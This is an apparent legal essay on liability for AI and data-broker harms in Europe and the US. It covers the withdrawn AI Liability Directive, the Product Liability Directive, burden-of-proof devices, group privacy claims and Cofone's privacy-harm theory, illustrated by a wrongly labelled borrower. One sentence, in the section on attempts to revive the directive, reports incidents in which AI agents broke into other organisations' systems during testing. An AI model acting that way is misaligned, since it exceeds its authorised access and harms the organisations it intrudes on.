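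Marta may fear that other lenders will see the label. This affects her control over information about her working life, and her fear has a specific basis because one lender has already bought the label. She would pass the test more easily if she knew who else had the label, and the secondary burden would require the broker to tell her. The test seems stricter than the position of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which treats loss of control as damage in itself.

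### Four legal devices

Legislation could go further in four ways. The simplest is disclosure of evidence, where a court orders a company to hand over documents. Marta wins if the bank's file shows that it refused her because she seemed to be unemployed, but she still loses if the bank recorded no reason.

A rebuttable presumption of causation would change that result. Marta would have to prove facts that make the link likely, for instance that the bank bought the label shortly before refusing her. The court would then assume that the label caused the refusal unless the broker proved otherwise. If the law instead reversed the burden of proof, she would not need to prove even those facts, and the broker would have to disprove the link from the start. The GDPR already reverses the burden of proof for fault.

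Strict liability makes a company pay for damage even if it was not at fault, but the claimant must still prove causation. Marta can already show that the broker acted illegally, so strict liability alone would not help her claim over the refusal.

| Rule | What Marta must prove about the refusal | Who loses if nobody can find out the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | The label caused it | Marta |
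| Disclosure of evidence | The label caused it, but she can use the companies' documents | Marta |
| Rebuttable presumption | Facts that make the link likely | The broker |
| Reversal of the burden | Nothing | The broker |
| Strict liability alone | The label caused it | Marta |

The effect of shifting the burden depends on the standard of proof. Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 60% chance that the label caused the refusal. Where "more likely than not" is enough, Marta wins whoever bears the burden, which matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced. German courts must be convinced, and German law names no figure for this. If it means 90% certainty, Marta loses when she bears the burden. With the burden reversed, the broker loses, because it would have to show with 90% certainty that the label made no difference, and the chance of that is only 40%. At that standard, the burden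 would decide every case where the chance that the label caused the refusal is between 10% and 90%.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that combined disclosure with a presumption. It would have made existing national claims easier to prove when an AI system was involved and someone was at fault, but it would not have created a new right to damages.

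A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system, if the claim was plausible and the claimant had already tried to get the evidence from the company. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Marta could probably have used this rule if the broker's software was advanced enough to count as AI.

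The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, calls the presumption a "presumption of causality", but it covered only the link between the company's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant had to show that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and it had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant also had to prove that the output caused the damage. A court could have presumed that the broker's carelessness led to the label, but Marta would have had to prove that the label led to the refusal. The order to disclose would have helped her more, especially against the bank.

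The proposal did offer her one big advantage by leaving national law to decide which losses count. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) lists violations of fundamental rights and purely financial losses among the damage the proposal could have covered.

#### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the official reason, "No foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have contributed, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, national governments had shown little interest,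 partly because the EU was also extending its product liability rules to software.

The European Parliament was divided over the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the conservative German member in charge of the proposal, called it a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). His party colleague Andreas Schwab wanted to see how the AI Act worked first. Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* reports that consumer groups had welcomed the proposal, while the technology industry considered the product liability rules sufficient. Parliament's consumer protection committee sided with the industry in May 2025, calling the directive premature and unnecessary.

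The Commission confirmed its decision in July, according to Euronews (2025), and formally withdrew the proposal in October. That December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

#### Attempts to revive it

Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei asked the Commission in 2025 to include an updated version in its next package of digital laws (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). The Commission did not, but Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to also cover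 the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" from the Council, and he pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Benifei objects that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, a weakness GDPR fines share.

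*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems during testing. The interest has little to do with credit scores, and an act written for those incidents might help a hacked company but not someone who was wrongly labelled.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The other half of the Commission's 2022 plan became law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected the date.

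The law now counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

Suppose the AI software in an insulin pump gives Marta the wrong dose and she ends up in hospital. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may also have to compile documents for the case in a form she can understand. If it refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

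Once the defect is proven, the court presumes that it caused the claimant's injury if such a defect typically causes such injuries. If the case is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would still be excessively difficult, she only needs to show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence.

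#### Why a refused borrower gets nothing

These are the rules that Marta would need against the broker and the bank, but the directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health,
- damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

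The €1,500 Marta paid in extra interest is a purely financial loss. The directive's preamble states that such losses, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. It also distinguishes destroying data from leaking them. If defective cloud software deletes her family photos, she can claim the cost of restoring them, but if it publishes them, she has to claim under the GDPR instead.

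She would have trouble even if her injury counted. If the refusal led to depression that a doctor certified, she could claim for the illness and the income she lost because of it, but not for the interest. She would also have to show that the software lacked the safety the public can expect, which is an odd test for a program that ranks borrowers. The label itself is not a product, because the preamble excludes information.

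A stalking victim whose attacker found her through a broker's website could at least show a physical injury. But the address is information, and a search tool that returned it correctly may not be defective.

Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, recommends suing the operators of AI systems under Article 82 of the GDPR to get around the gap left by the AI Liability Directive. The AI Act gives injured people no damages claim, but AI systems often process personal data, so the GDPR can apply. An Article 82 claim covers privacy harm and financial loss but has none of the new presumptions, so Marta would be bringing the same claim she couldn't prove.

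#### National laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. A few months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Baird (2026) gave the same number in September. Twelve more countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Austria and six others had taken first steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. More countries have probably finished since then. In countries that miss the deadline, claimants can't simply rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments.

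National rules may also vary, although the directive generally forbids stricter or weaker ones. The Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and a court may find this incompatible with the directive. Belgium's government acknowledges that the duty to disclose evidence goes beyond existing Belgian procedure. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that claimants may start suing in the country with the most favourable rules.

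None of these variations extends the directive to privacy harm. However, the directive does not affect other liability rules, so a country could try to introduce similar presumptions for GDPR claims. Those presumptions might conflict with the Court of Justice's case law on what claimants must prove.

### Hacker's proposal

In 2023, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany, called both of the Commission's proposals "half-hearted". The AI Liability Directive required fault, while the product liability rules supposedly imposed strict liability. Hacker considers this difference fictional and would replace both directives with a single regulation, in which the type of liability would depend on whether society wants an AI system to cause any harm.

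Hacker proposes strict liability, with no need to prove fault or a defect, for high-risk systems that should not hurt anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Credit scoring systems are different because they exist to rank people and reject some of them, so even a perfect one would disappoint applicants who could not repay. Their operators would face only rebuttable presumptions that the system was defective or the company was at fault, and that this caused the damage. Presumptions would also apply to small companies and to AI that is not high-risk, while consumers who use AI would normally be liable only for their own fault. To give companies legal certainty, Hacker also proposes safe harbours, which would protect companies that meet set standards, expressed in numbers where possible.

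This would help Marta. If the presumption covered the refusal as well as the label, the broker would have to show that the label was sound or that the bank would have refused her anyway. It could hardly show that the label was sound, since she had a job all along.

But the distinction is less clear for Marta than for someone who was refused because of real debts. Society may accept that lenders turn people down without accepting that they do so because of false information. A lender can reply that every scoring system makes some mistakes, and that a strictly liable company would pay for all of them, including the unavoidable ones. A presumption is a reasonable compromise if the company has to show that its method was good. A numerical safe harbour could undermine this. If it required 90% accuracy and the broker's labels were 95% accurate, Marta might get nothing even though her label was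 wrong.

A European Parliament study published in July 2025 goes further. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, it concludes that neither of the Commission's directives deals adequately with high-risk AI, as the AI Act defines it, and recommends strict liability for such systems. Taken literally, the recommendation would cover credit scoring. Marta would still need to prove that the label caused the refusal, so Hacker's milder rule would help her more.

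### Trade secrets, cost and undeserved payments

Companies fear that disclosure will reveal how their models work to competitors or to people who want to manipulate their scores. The Product Liability Directive lets courts limit who sees confidential documents and who attends the hearing, or release redacted versions. This protects the company, but if only the judge sees the model, nobody on Marta's side can spot a mistake in it. It would be better to have an independent expert, bound to secrecy, examine the model. Marta mostly needs the bank's reasons for the refusal and the broker's record of how it obtained her data, and neither reveals a valuable formula. The directive's disclosure rules don't cover companies the claimant hasn't sued, so under similar rules for privacy claims she might have to sue the bank just to see its file.

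Cost is a more serious objection. If compiling the documents costs the broker €3,000 and Marta is claiming €1,500, the broker would save money by paying her even if she were wrong. People with weak claims could take advantage of this. The problem shrinks when many people sue over the same model, since €3,000 spread over 1,000 claims is €3 per claim. Some costs also arise before anyone sues. Reed Smith advises companies to review their record keeping, supplier contracts and insurance because of the new directive, and notes that in many EU countries disclosure could extend to advice from their in-house lawyers. Kokalari objects that more regulation would put European AI developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors. That argument is weaker for a credit broker, because foreign rivals selling in Europe would face the same rules there.

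Presumptions of causation also make companies pay for some losses they did not cause. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people after buying illegal, incorrect labels from a data broker, and each person loses €1,500. The labels were decisive for 60 of them, but nobody recorded which 60. If a court demands near certainty, the broker pays nothing, although it caused €90,000 in losses. If the court presumes causation, the broker pays €150,000, including €60,000 to people the bank would have refused anyway. The presumption comes closer to the actual damage in this case, but if the labels had been decisive for only ten people, the broker would still pay €150,000, ten times the damage it caused.

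A presumption of causation is fair only where causation is already likely. In a case like *SCHUFA*, where a low score almost always led to a refusal, the presumption would rarely be wrong. If a bank treats a label as one factor among twenty, the label is less likely to have caused a refusal, and a court should ask for more evidence before presuming that it did.

Better records would reduce these errors, and a presumption would give the broker a reason to want them. The broker could sell the label only to a bank that agrees to record why it refuses someone.

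## Group claims over data trading and profiling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice values a loss of control over personal data at about €100, and someone who sues alone for that amount can expect to lose money. In most European countries, the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs. Suppose Marta sues her broker and will receive €100 if she wins or owe €1,000 in costs if she loses. She would need a 91% chance of winning to break even, without counting her time. If the case depended on how the broker's model works, a single expert report could cost more than €10,000.

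Proving that a broker acted illegally takes much the same work for one claimant as for a million. If it costs €2 million, that is €20 each for 100,000 people and €2 each for a million. Few people will pay even €2 towards a lawsuit that may fail, so many group claims rely on litigation funding, in which an investor pays the costs, takes a share of any winnings and loses the money if the case fails.

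An opt-in group includes only people who sign up. An opt-out group includes everyone affected except those who choose to leave, and the judgment binds all who stay. American courts must first certify a class by deciding that the claims have enough in common and that the people bringing the case can represent the rest. Dutch courts make a similar check when deciding whether a claim is admissible.

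For small claims, the choice between opt-in and opt-out can decide whether anyone sues. Suppose a funder would receive 25% of each €100 award and thinks the case has a 70% chance of success. Its expected income is €17.50 per person, so it needs about 114,000 people to cover costs of €2 million. Only about 2,000 people signed up with Cobin Claims over Austrian Post's party-affinity data, which at these rates would give the funder an expected income of €35,000.

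### European rules

Article 80 of the GDPR leaves damages claims by organisations to national law. The Representative Actions Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, has applied since June 2023 and covers GDPR violations. It requires every member state to let "qualified entities", such as consumer organisations, ask a court to stop an illegal practice and to order compensation. Each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. Where a country permits outside funding, the funder may not steer the case against the consumers' interests or finance a claim against its own competitor.

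National versions differ widely. Germany uses opt-in but lets people register until three weeks after the final hearing, when they may have some idea of how the case is going. It also caps a funder's share at 10%, so the funder in the example would need about 286,000 people. Austria also uses opt-in and requires at least 50 claimants. noyb's case against CRIF follows the Austrian procedure. The Netherlands and Portugal allow opt-out claims for their own residents.

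The Netherlands has attracted many privacy claims. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) counts nine Dutch qualified entities, five of them devoted to privacy. One of the nine, SOMI, has sued several large technology companies there and brought similar cases in Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Denmark. Courts in other member states must presume that a qualified entity may sue. In May 2026, however, an Amsterdam court asked SOMI how much money it had for its case against X and how much control it kept over it, because the same funding covered its other lawsuits.

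Organisations can also sue without claiming damages. Germany's federation of consumer organisations objected to a statement on Facebook's registration page in 2015 that the service "is and remains free". In November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice that handing over personal data for commercial use can be a form of payment (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges, but if they agree, claimants may find it easier to argue that their data have a price. Such a ruling would help people in a broker's files less, since they never exchanged their data for a service.

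#### Whether opt-out damages claims are legal

Since 2020 a Dutch law, the WAMCA, has allowed opt-out claims for damages. The court first checks the organisation and the claim, then appoints one organisation to represent the group. People can opt out after that appointment and again if the parties settle.

An opt-out claim may conflict with Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets organisations claim damages for people who have given them a mandate, because the members of an opt-out group have not given one. The question arose in a case that the Dutch foundation SDBN brought against Amazon. PONT Data&Privacy's *Rotterdam court asks preliminary questions on class action against Amazon* (2024) reports that SDBN acts for about 5 million account holders. In August 2025 the Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR rules out opt-out claims, and whether it matters that people can opt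 out at two points. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025) lists the questions, which also cover whether the Netherlands may add its own admissibility rules.

Article 80 lets countries waive the mandate for some actions but does not list damages claims among them, which suggests that EU legislators wanted people to decide individually whether to claim money. The later directive supports the opposite view, since it expressly covers the GDPR and lets countries use opt-out claims. If the Court requires a mandate, Dutch organisations will have to recruit claimants one by one, and funding their cases will be much less attractive.

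### The case against Oracle and Salesforce

In August 2020 a newly created foundation, The Privacy Collective, sued the American software companies Oracle and Salesforce in Amsterdam. According to the Rechtbank Amsterdam's summary of the allegations, the companies collected data through cookies, added information from other sources and worked on people's profiles every day to build as complete a picture as possible of their characteristics and interests. They then allegedly shared the profiles in real-time advertising auctions. Oracle dismissed the claim as a "shake-down", according to DutchNews.nl (2020).

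The foundation wants €500 from each company for each of about ten million Dutch internet users, or €5 billion per company. So far the courts have dealt only with whether it may bring the case. Houthoff's *Damages class action against Oracle and Salesforce admissible* (2024) describes the first two rulings. In December 2021 the district court rejected the claim because the foundation had not shown enough support. About 75,000 people had clicked a "like" button on its website, but the site had not made clear what they were supporting, and the foundation had not recorded who they were.

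The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2024. It found that support from a "not insignificant" number of people was enough, and it gave weight to the backing of established civil society organisations. It also examined the foundation's relationship with its funder, Innsworth, without asking to see the funding agreement. The director who decided to appeal had taken the post on Innsworth's recommendation, but the foundation had since acquired a full board.

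Salesforce and Oracle took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In its appeal, Salesforce (2024) put the funder's share at 10% to 25%, or €1 billion to €2.5 billion if the foundation won its full claim. It also accused the foundation of using likes and aggressive advertising during the lawsuit to make up for its lack of support.

On 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling. An organisation bringing a group claim needs the support of a "sufficiently large" part of the group, because the judgment on its claim will bind every member who does not opt out. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) notes that the court set no percentage. Anonymous likes are not enough, since someone must be able to check that the people who clicked belong to the group. But people don't have to register as members, and support from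 other organisations still counts.

Even if every like were genuine, 75,000 is only 0.75% of ten million. In a similar case against TikTok, the district court accepted organisations that between 1% and 8.7% of the people affected had joined. The test is harder to pass for hidden profiling, because people who don't know about a profile can't support a lawsuit over it. An organisation suing an obscure broker would have to spend heavily on publicity to show that it represents the people affected.

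The Court of Appeal in The Hague must now reassess the foundation's support and decide whether the claims for financial damage are similar enough to hear together. If the foundation passes, the case would normally return to the district court in Amsterdam, which would face the Article 80 question from the Amazon case. More than six years after the lawsuit began, no court has ruled on whether the profiling was legal.

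### Why *Lloyd v Google* failed

Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, tried to sue Google without examining each person's damage. Google had allegedly bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser in 2011 and 2012 to track iPhone users. Lloyd sued on behalf of more than 4 million people in England and Wales under an old procedural rule that works much like opt-out, and suggested £750 for each person, or about £3 billion in total.

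The UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the case in November 2021. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied to the case, people could claim compensation for financial damage or distress caused by a violation, but not for losing control of their data. Lloyd had offered no evidence of individual damage, because presenting it would have made a single group claim impossible.

Lloyd's lawyers argued that everyone should receive at least the amount due to the least affected member of the group. The court replied that this amount was nothing. If nobody knows which websites a person visited, what Google collected or how it used the data, the least affected member is someone whose phone received a tracking cookie and who suffered no further effect.

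Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, said Lloyd could instead have asked for a ruling that Google broke the law, which individuals could then have used to claim damages. But the ruling would have earned the funder nothing, and few people would have brought their own claims for a small sum.

The ruling did not interpret the GDPR. A court that follows the German view of loss of control would reject the ruling's first reason, but would still have to decide whether every member of a group had lost control of something, and what that was.

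British claimants have since tried other methods. In *Farley v Paymaster*, members of a police pension scheme sued as named individuals after their statements went to old addresses. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal let the claims proceed without requiring proof that anyone had opened the letters or that the damage was serious. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2025 to hear an appeal. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal scholar, is suing Meta under competition law, which has its own opt-out procedure for group claims.

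### American settlements and verdicts

American class actions for damages are usually opt-out, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. Some laws also set a fixed sum per violation, so claimants don't have to prove how much each person lost. Four recent cases are the closest to data trading.

| Case | Law | Amount | Average before fees | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, data brokerage | Privacy and wiretapping laws | $115 million | Depends on number of claims | Settlement upheld on appeal, February 2026 |
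| Clearview, face database | Mainly Illinois biometrics law | 23% of the company, then worth about $52 million | Depends on the company's value | Trial court approval, March 2025 |
| Google, app activity | Californian privacy rights | $425.7 million | $4.34 per phone | Google appealed, September 2026 |
| Meta, Flo Health app | California Invasion of Privacy Act | $5,000 per violation, possibly billions in total | Unclear | Jury found Meta liable, August 2025 |

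The Oracle case is the closest American counterpart to the Dutch one. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Endorses Oracle Privacy Settlement*, privacy advocates accused Oracle of tracking people online and combining that data with data from outside brokers. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s $115 Million Deal Affirmed After Ad Tech Arm Shuttered* (2026) reports that each claimant was to receive an equal share. One class member objected that the claims could have been worth $100 billion and that residents of some states had stronger ones, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms $115M Oracle Data Collection Settlement Over Objections* (2026). The appeals court accepted the equal shares and the trial judge's assessment of the risks of continuing the lawsuit.

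Clearview has not paid its European fines, and it did not have enough money for a large settlement in the United States. The settlement therefore gave the people whose faces it had copied a right to 23% of the company's value. They can collect this if the company is sold or goes public, or they can demand a share of its revenue instead, so they get more if Clearview's business grows. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its conduct. In an earlier settlement in 2022, Clearview had agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States.

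The Google case concerned people who had switched off a setting called "Web & App Activity" but whose data Google continued to collect from other companies' apps. Fortune (2025) puts the number of phones involved at about 98 million. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* notes that the jury awarded far less than the $31 billion the users had requested.

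The users then asked the judge to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits, stop the collection and destroy any models built with the data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief* (2026) refuses all of this. The judge reasoned that Google had been wrong to mislead people, but that the collection was not illegal in itself and Google had since rewritten its explanation. Google may also keep using the data it collected illegally, because the judge considered the damages to have already covered the data's value. European authorities have more power, since they can in some cases order a company to delete a model.

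The Flo Health verdict could cost far more because damages are fixed at $5,000 per violation. Women record their periods and pregnancies in the Flo app, and the jury found that Meta had illegally collected what they entered. The women's lawyers estimated that about 1.6 million people might claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, that would be $8 billion. Google settled its part of the case for $48 million, and Flo settled for $8 million. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) puts that group at roughly 12 million people, so the settlements come to less than $5 per person. European courts could not award a fixed $5,000 under the GDPR, because its damages may only compensate for actual damage.

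### One model, different inferences

If a broker scores a million people with the same model, a court may be able to decide for all of them at once whether the broker had a legal basis. It may still have to examine the effects person by person, because the scores differ in whether they are accurate, whether they reveal a political opinion, and whether the broker sells them. Buyers also use the scores differently, for example to send a leaflet or to refuse a loan.

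In the Google case, the company gave a similar reason for dissolving the class. The lead claimant, Anibal Rodriguez, objected to Google receiving data from his sleep apnoea app but not from a shopping app, and every user had a different set of apps. The judge kept the class together because Google had misled everyone in the same way. It was enough that the data could have helped Google build a fuller picture of a person, "even if Google never put that picture together", so the users won without having to prove what Google had actually inferred. People harmed by a data broker can rarely argue that they were all misled in the same way, because the broker never promised them anything.

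A case about job applications deals with scores more directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and got none. He alleges that its AI tools discriminate against people over 40. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its tools differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejects this for now, because everyone allegedly had to compete under the same scoring system. The ruling only allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants, who must opt in. Workday can challenge the group again once there is more evidence. Discrimination law also makes a common question easier to establish because it lets claimants prove a system's effect on a whole age group, but the GDPR has no equivalent rule for damages.

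The US Supreme Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and added a warning to the files of those who matched. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of it. The class had 8,185 members, all wrongly flagged by the same crude method, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses during the period in question. The court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 members could not claim damages over the warning, because a false label that stays in a company's files has not caused concrete harm.

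That ruling rests on the US Constitution and does not bind European courts, but it shows that most people in a group can get nothing even when the same illegal method was used on all of them. Some of the 6,332 people might have had a claim under the German view of loss of control, although they never had control over the warning, just as Marta never had control over her score.

Dutch appeal judges have been more willing to keep such groups together. In the Oracle and Salesforce case, the Court of Appeal thought it quite possible that some users had suffered no damage, but it accepted the claims for non-material damage because they concerned the same violations. In the TikTok case, the district court had ruled that such damage was too individual. Houthoff reports that the Court of Appeal reversed this and suggested dividing users into categories. Both appeal decisions concerned whether the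 case could go ahead. None of these European rulings has awarded group damages for inferred scores, so the method remains untested.

Dividing claimants into categories would separate some of Marta's problems but not solve the hardest one. Suppose the broker illegally labels a million people "likely unemployed" and sells 400,000 of the labels. A flat €100 for everyone would cost the broker €100 million and compensate 600,000 people for labels that nobody bought. Someone who paid €1,500 in extra interest because of the label would be €1,400 short, and in an opt-out group might be unable to sue for the rest. That person belongs in a separate category, but to join it they would have to prove why a bank refused them a loan.

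A group claim could include evidence that Marta cannot produce alone. Suppose 10,000 of the people whose labels the broker sold applied for loans, and banks refused 3,000 of them. If banks refuse only 10% of otherwise similar applicants without the label, they would have refused about 1,000 anyway. The label therefore caused about 2,000 refusals, though nobody knows which. If each of those refusals caused €1,500 in damage, the total would be €3 million, and a court could divide it equally among all 3,000 refused applicants, giving each €1,000. The broker would pay roughly the right total, but about a third of the recipients would have lost nothing because of the label. A European court that requires proof of each person's damage might reject the method for that reason.

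### Fees, small payments and unchanged conduct

Critics of group claims often point to what the lawyers earn. Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M* reports that the lawyers in the app activity case were awarded $146.8 million, about a third of the verdict. If Google loses its appeal, about $2.85 per phone will be left after the lawyers are paid. In October 2026 a judge approved a $68 million settlement over Google's voice assistant. Rijo's (2026) *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* reports that the lawyers receive $22.7 million and 1.49 million claimants receive between $2 and $56 each.

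Judges supervise these fees. In another consumer case against Google, a judge rejected a request for $85 million because the billing records were "utterly lacking" in information about the work, according to Law360's *Google Users' $85M Fee Ask Stalls Over 'Utterly Lacking' Bill*. A percentage fee can look excessive after a victory even though the lawyers risked years of unpaid work. But a funder or lawyer who has already spent millions may prefer a quick settlement to a better one, and people due a few dollars have little reason to check the settlement.

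The opposite conflict can also arise. Innsworth, the funder behind the Dutch case, also financed a British claim against Mastercard on behalf of about 44 million consumers. When their representative, Walter Merricks, settled for £200 million, Innsworth objected that the amount was too low.

The objection about conduct is more serious for data brokers, because a payment does not remove anyone from a database. *$115M Oracle Privacy Rights Class Action Settlement* lists Oracle's promises, which include auditing its customers' compliance with privacy rules and not saving text that people type into other companies' web forms. However, shortly before it agreed to settle, Oracle had announced that it would close its advertising business, so the promises mostly restricted a business it was already leaving. In a case about Chrome's Incognito mode, by contrast, Google agreed to delete data and change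 its policies but paid users nothing.

Supporters of group claims reply that small payments can add up to a deterrent. The $425.7 million verdict against Google is about as large as the €403 million fine that Ireland imposed on it over location data, and neither required the affected users to sue individually. IAPP argues that staff and budgets limit what regulators can do, while the number of people who could bring a private claim keeps growing. Private claims can therefore add enforcement capacity, but they deter a company only if funders think it is worth suing. A mid-sized broker with an annual turnover of €5 million could not pay 100,000 people €100 each.

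Without the small payments that group claims can bring, most people would realistically get nothing. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that the named claimants continued on their own after a judge refused to certify a class of Chrome users who said Google had tracked them without their consent. Any other user who wants compensation now has to file a separate lawsuit.

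## Liability for the harm that data use causes

A European claimant, alone or in a group, must show that a company broke the GDPR before a court will consider damages. In an interview that the Institute for Ethics in AI released in January 2026, Ignacio Cofone suggests removing that condition by adding one provision to data protection statutes. A company would be liable if it exploited people by "privately benefiting from using their information against them", or by profiting from exposing them to known harms. It would have to pay for the harm they suffered, even if it had followed every specific rule, such as those on consent.

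According to Bambauer, Jessica Litman had already proposed a tort remedy for invasions of data privacy in 2000. Tort law decides when someone must compensate another person for harm, whether or not they have a contract. Cofone's later version, in *The Privacy Fallacy*, rests on a detailed account of what the harm is. Law professors discussed the book on the American blog Balkinization in December 2024, and Cofone replied two months later.

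### Loss, harm and consequences

Courts often consider only what a privacy violation led to, such as a stolen identity or a lost job. Cofone calls these results consequential harm and distinguishes them from privacy loss and privacy harm, which come earlier.

A privacy loss occurs whenever somebody learns more about a person. The term is neutral. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) gives the example of Google improving its estimate of what someone would pay for a flight. That person has lost some privacy, even if they never notice.

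*Privacy Harms* (Cofone and Robertson, 2018) provides a way to measure privacy loss. In its model, an observer has a belief about someone and uses Bayesian statistics to update it with new evidence. The person's privacy is the standard deviation of that belief, meaning how widely the observer's guesses are spread. Suppose a broker guesses that Marta earns €35,000, with a standard deviation of €10,000, and then buys records that reduce the deviation to €6,000. Marta has lost privacy, although the broker still doesn't know her exact income.

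The measure works less well for yes-or-no traits, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) for an estimated probability p. When Marta's broker knew nothing about her, it put the chance that she supports the party at 20%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40. Its research raised the estimate to 61% and the standard deviation to 0.49, so by this measure she has more privacy than before. The broker's uncertainty falls on average across everyone it scores, but a court dealing with Marta alone would need another measure, perhaps how far the estimate moved.

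A privacy harm is a privacy loss that is also a wrong. Zeide quotes the definition in Cofone's book, "the wrong of producing unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain". The loss must also violate a value that society recognises in privacy, such as autonomy, trust, intimacy or democratic self-government. A court would decide this by looking at who is involved, the kind of information, and how the company collected, used or shared it. Cofone calls the typical case informational exploitation, in which a more powerful company profits from people's information and disregards their wellbeing. One of his examples is Grindr, which shared its users' sexual orientation and HIV status with other companies.

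In the interview, Cofone uses a story about an employee with an invisible disability to explain why privacy harm needs separate treatment. A malicious colleague reveals the disability to their prejudiced employer, who dismisses the employee. If a court made the employer pay for the dismissal, the employee would still have no remedy for the colleague's betrayal.

Cofone's texts do not settle on one standard of fault. Suppose a credit agency carefully builds a lawful score, and a phone company turns away a reliable payer because of it. Under the negligence standard in Cofone's comparison with driving, the agency would owe nothing because it was careful. According to Zeide, Cofone's book instead proposes strict liability for consequential harm, as in product liability and environmental law, because companies control both the likelihood and the size of the harm. The agency would then have to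 pay. Under the provision from the interview, the customer would first have to show exploitation, which is difficult when the agency has been careful, so that provision would help fewer people than the book's scheme.

### Party labels and video recommendations

Austrian Post's use of party affinities fits the book's definition of privacy harm well. The company profited from guessing people's political preferences, which are clearly linked to democratic self-government, and most people did not know it was guessing. The wording from the interview fits less well, because someone who received a leaflet from a party they like would struggle to argue that the company had used their information against them.

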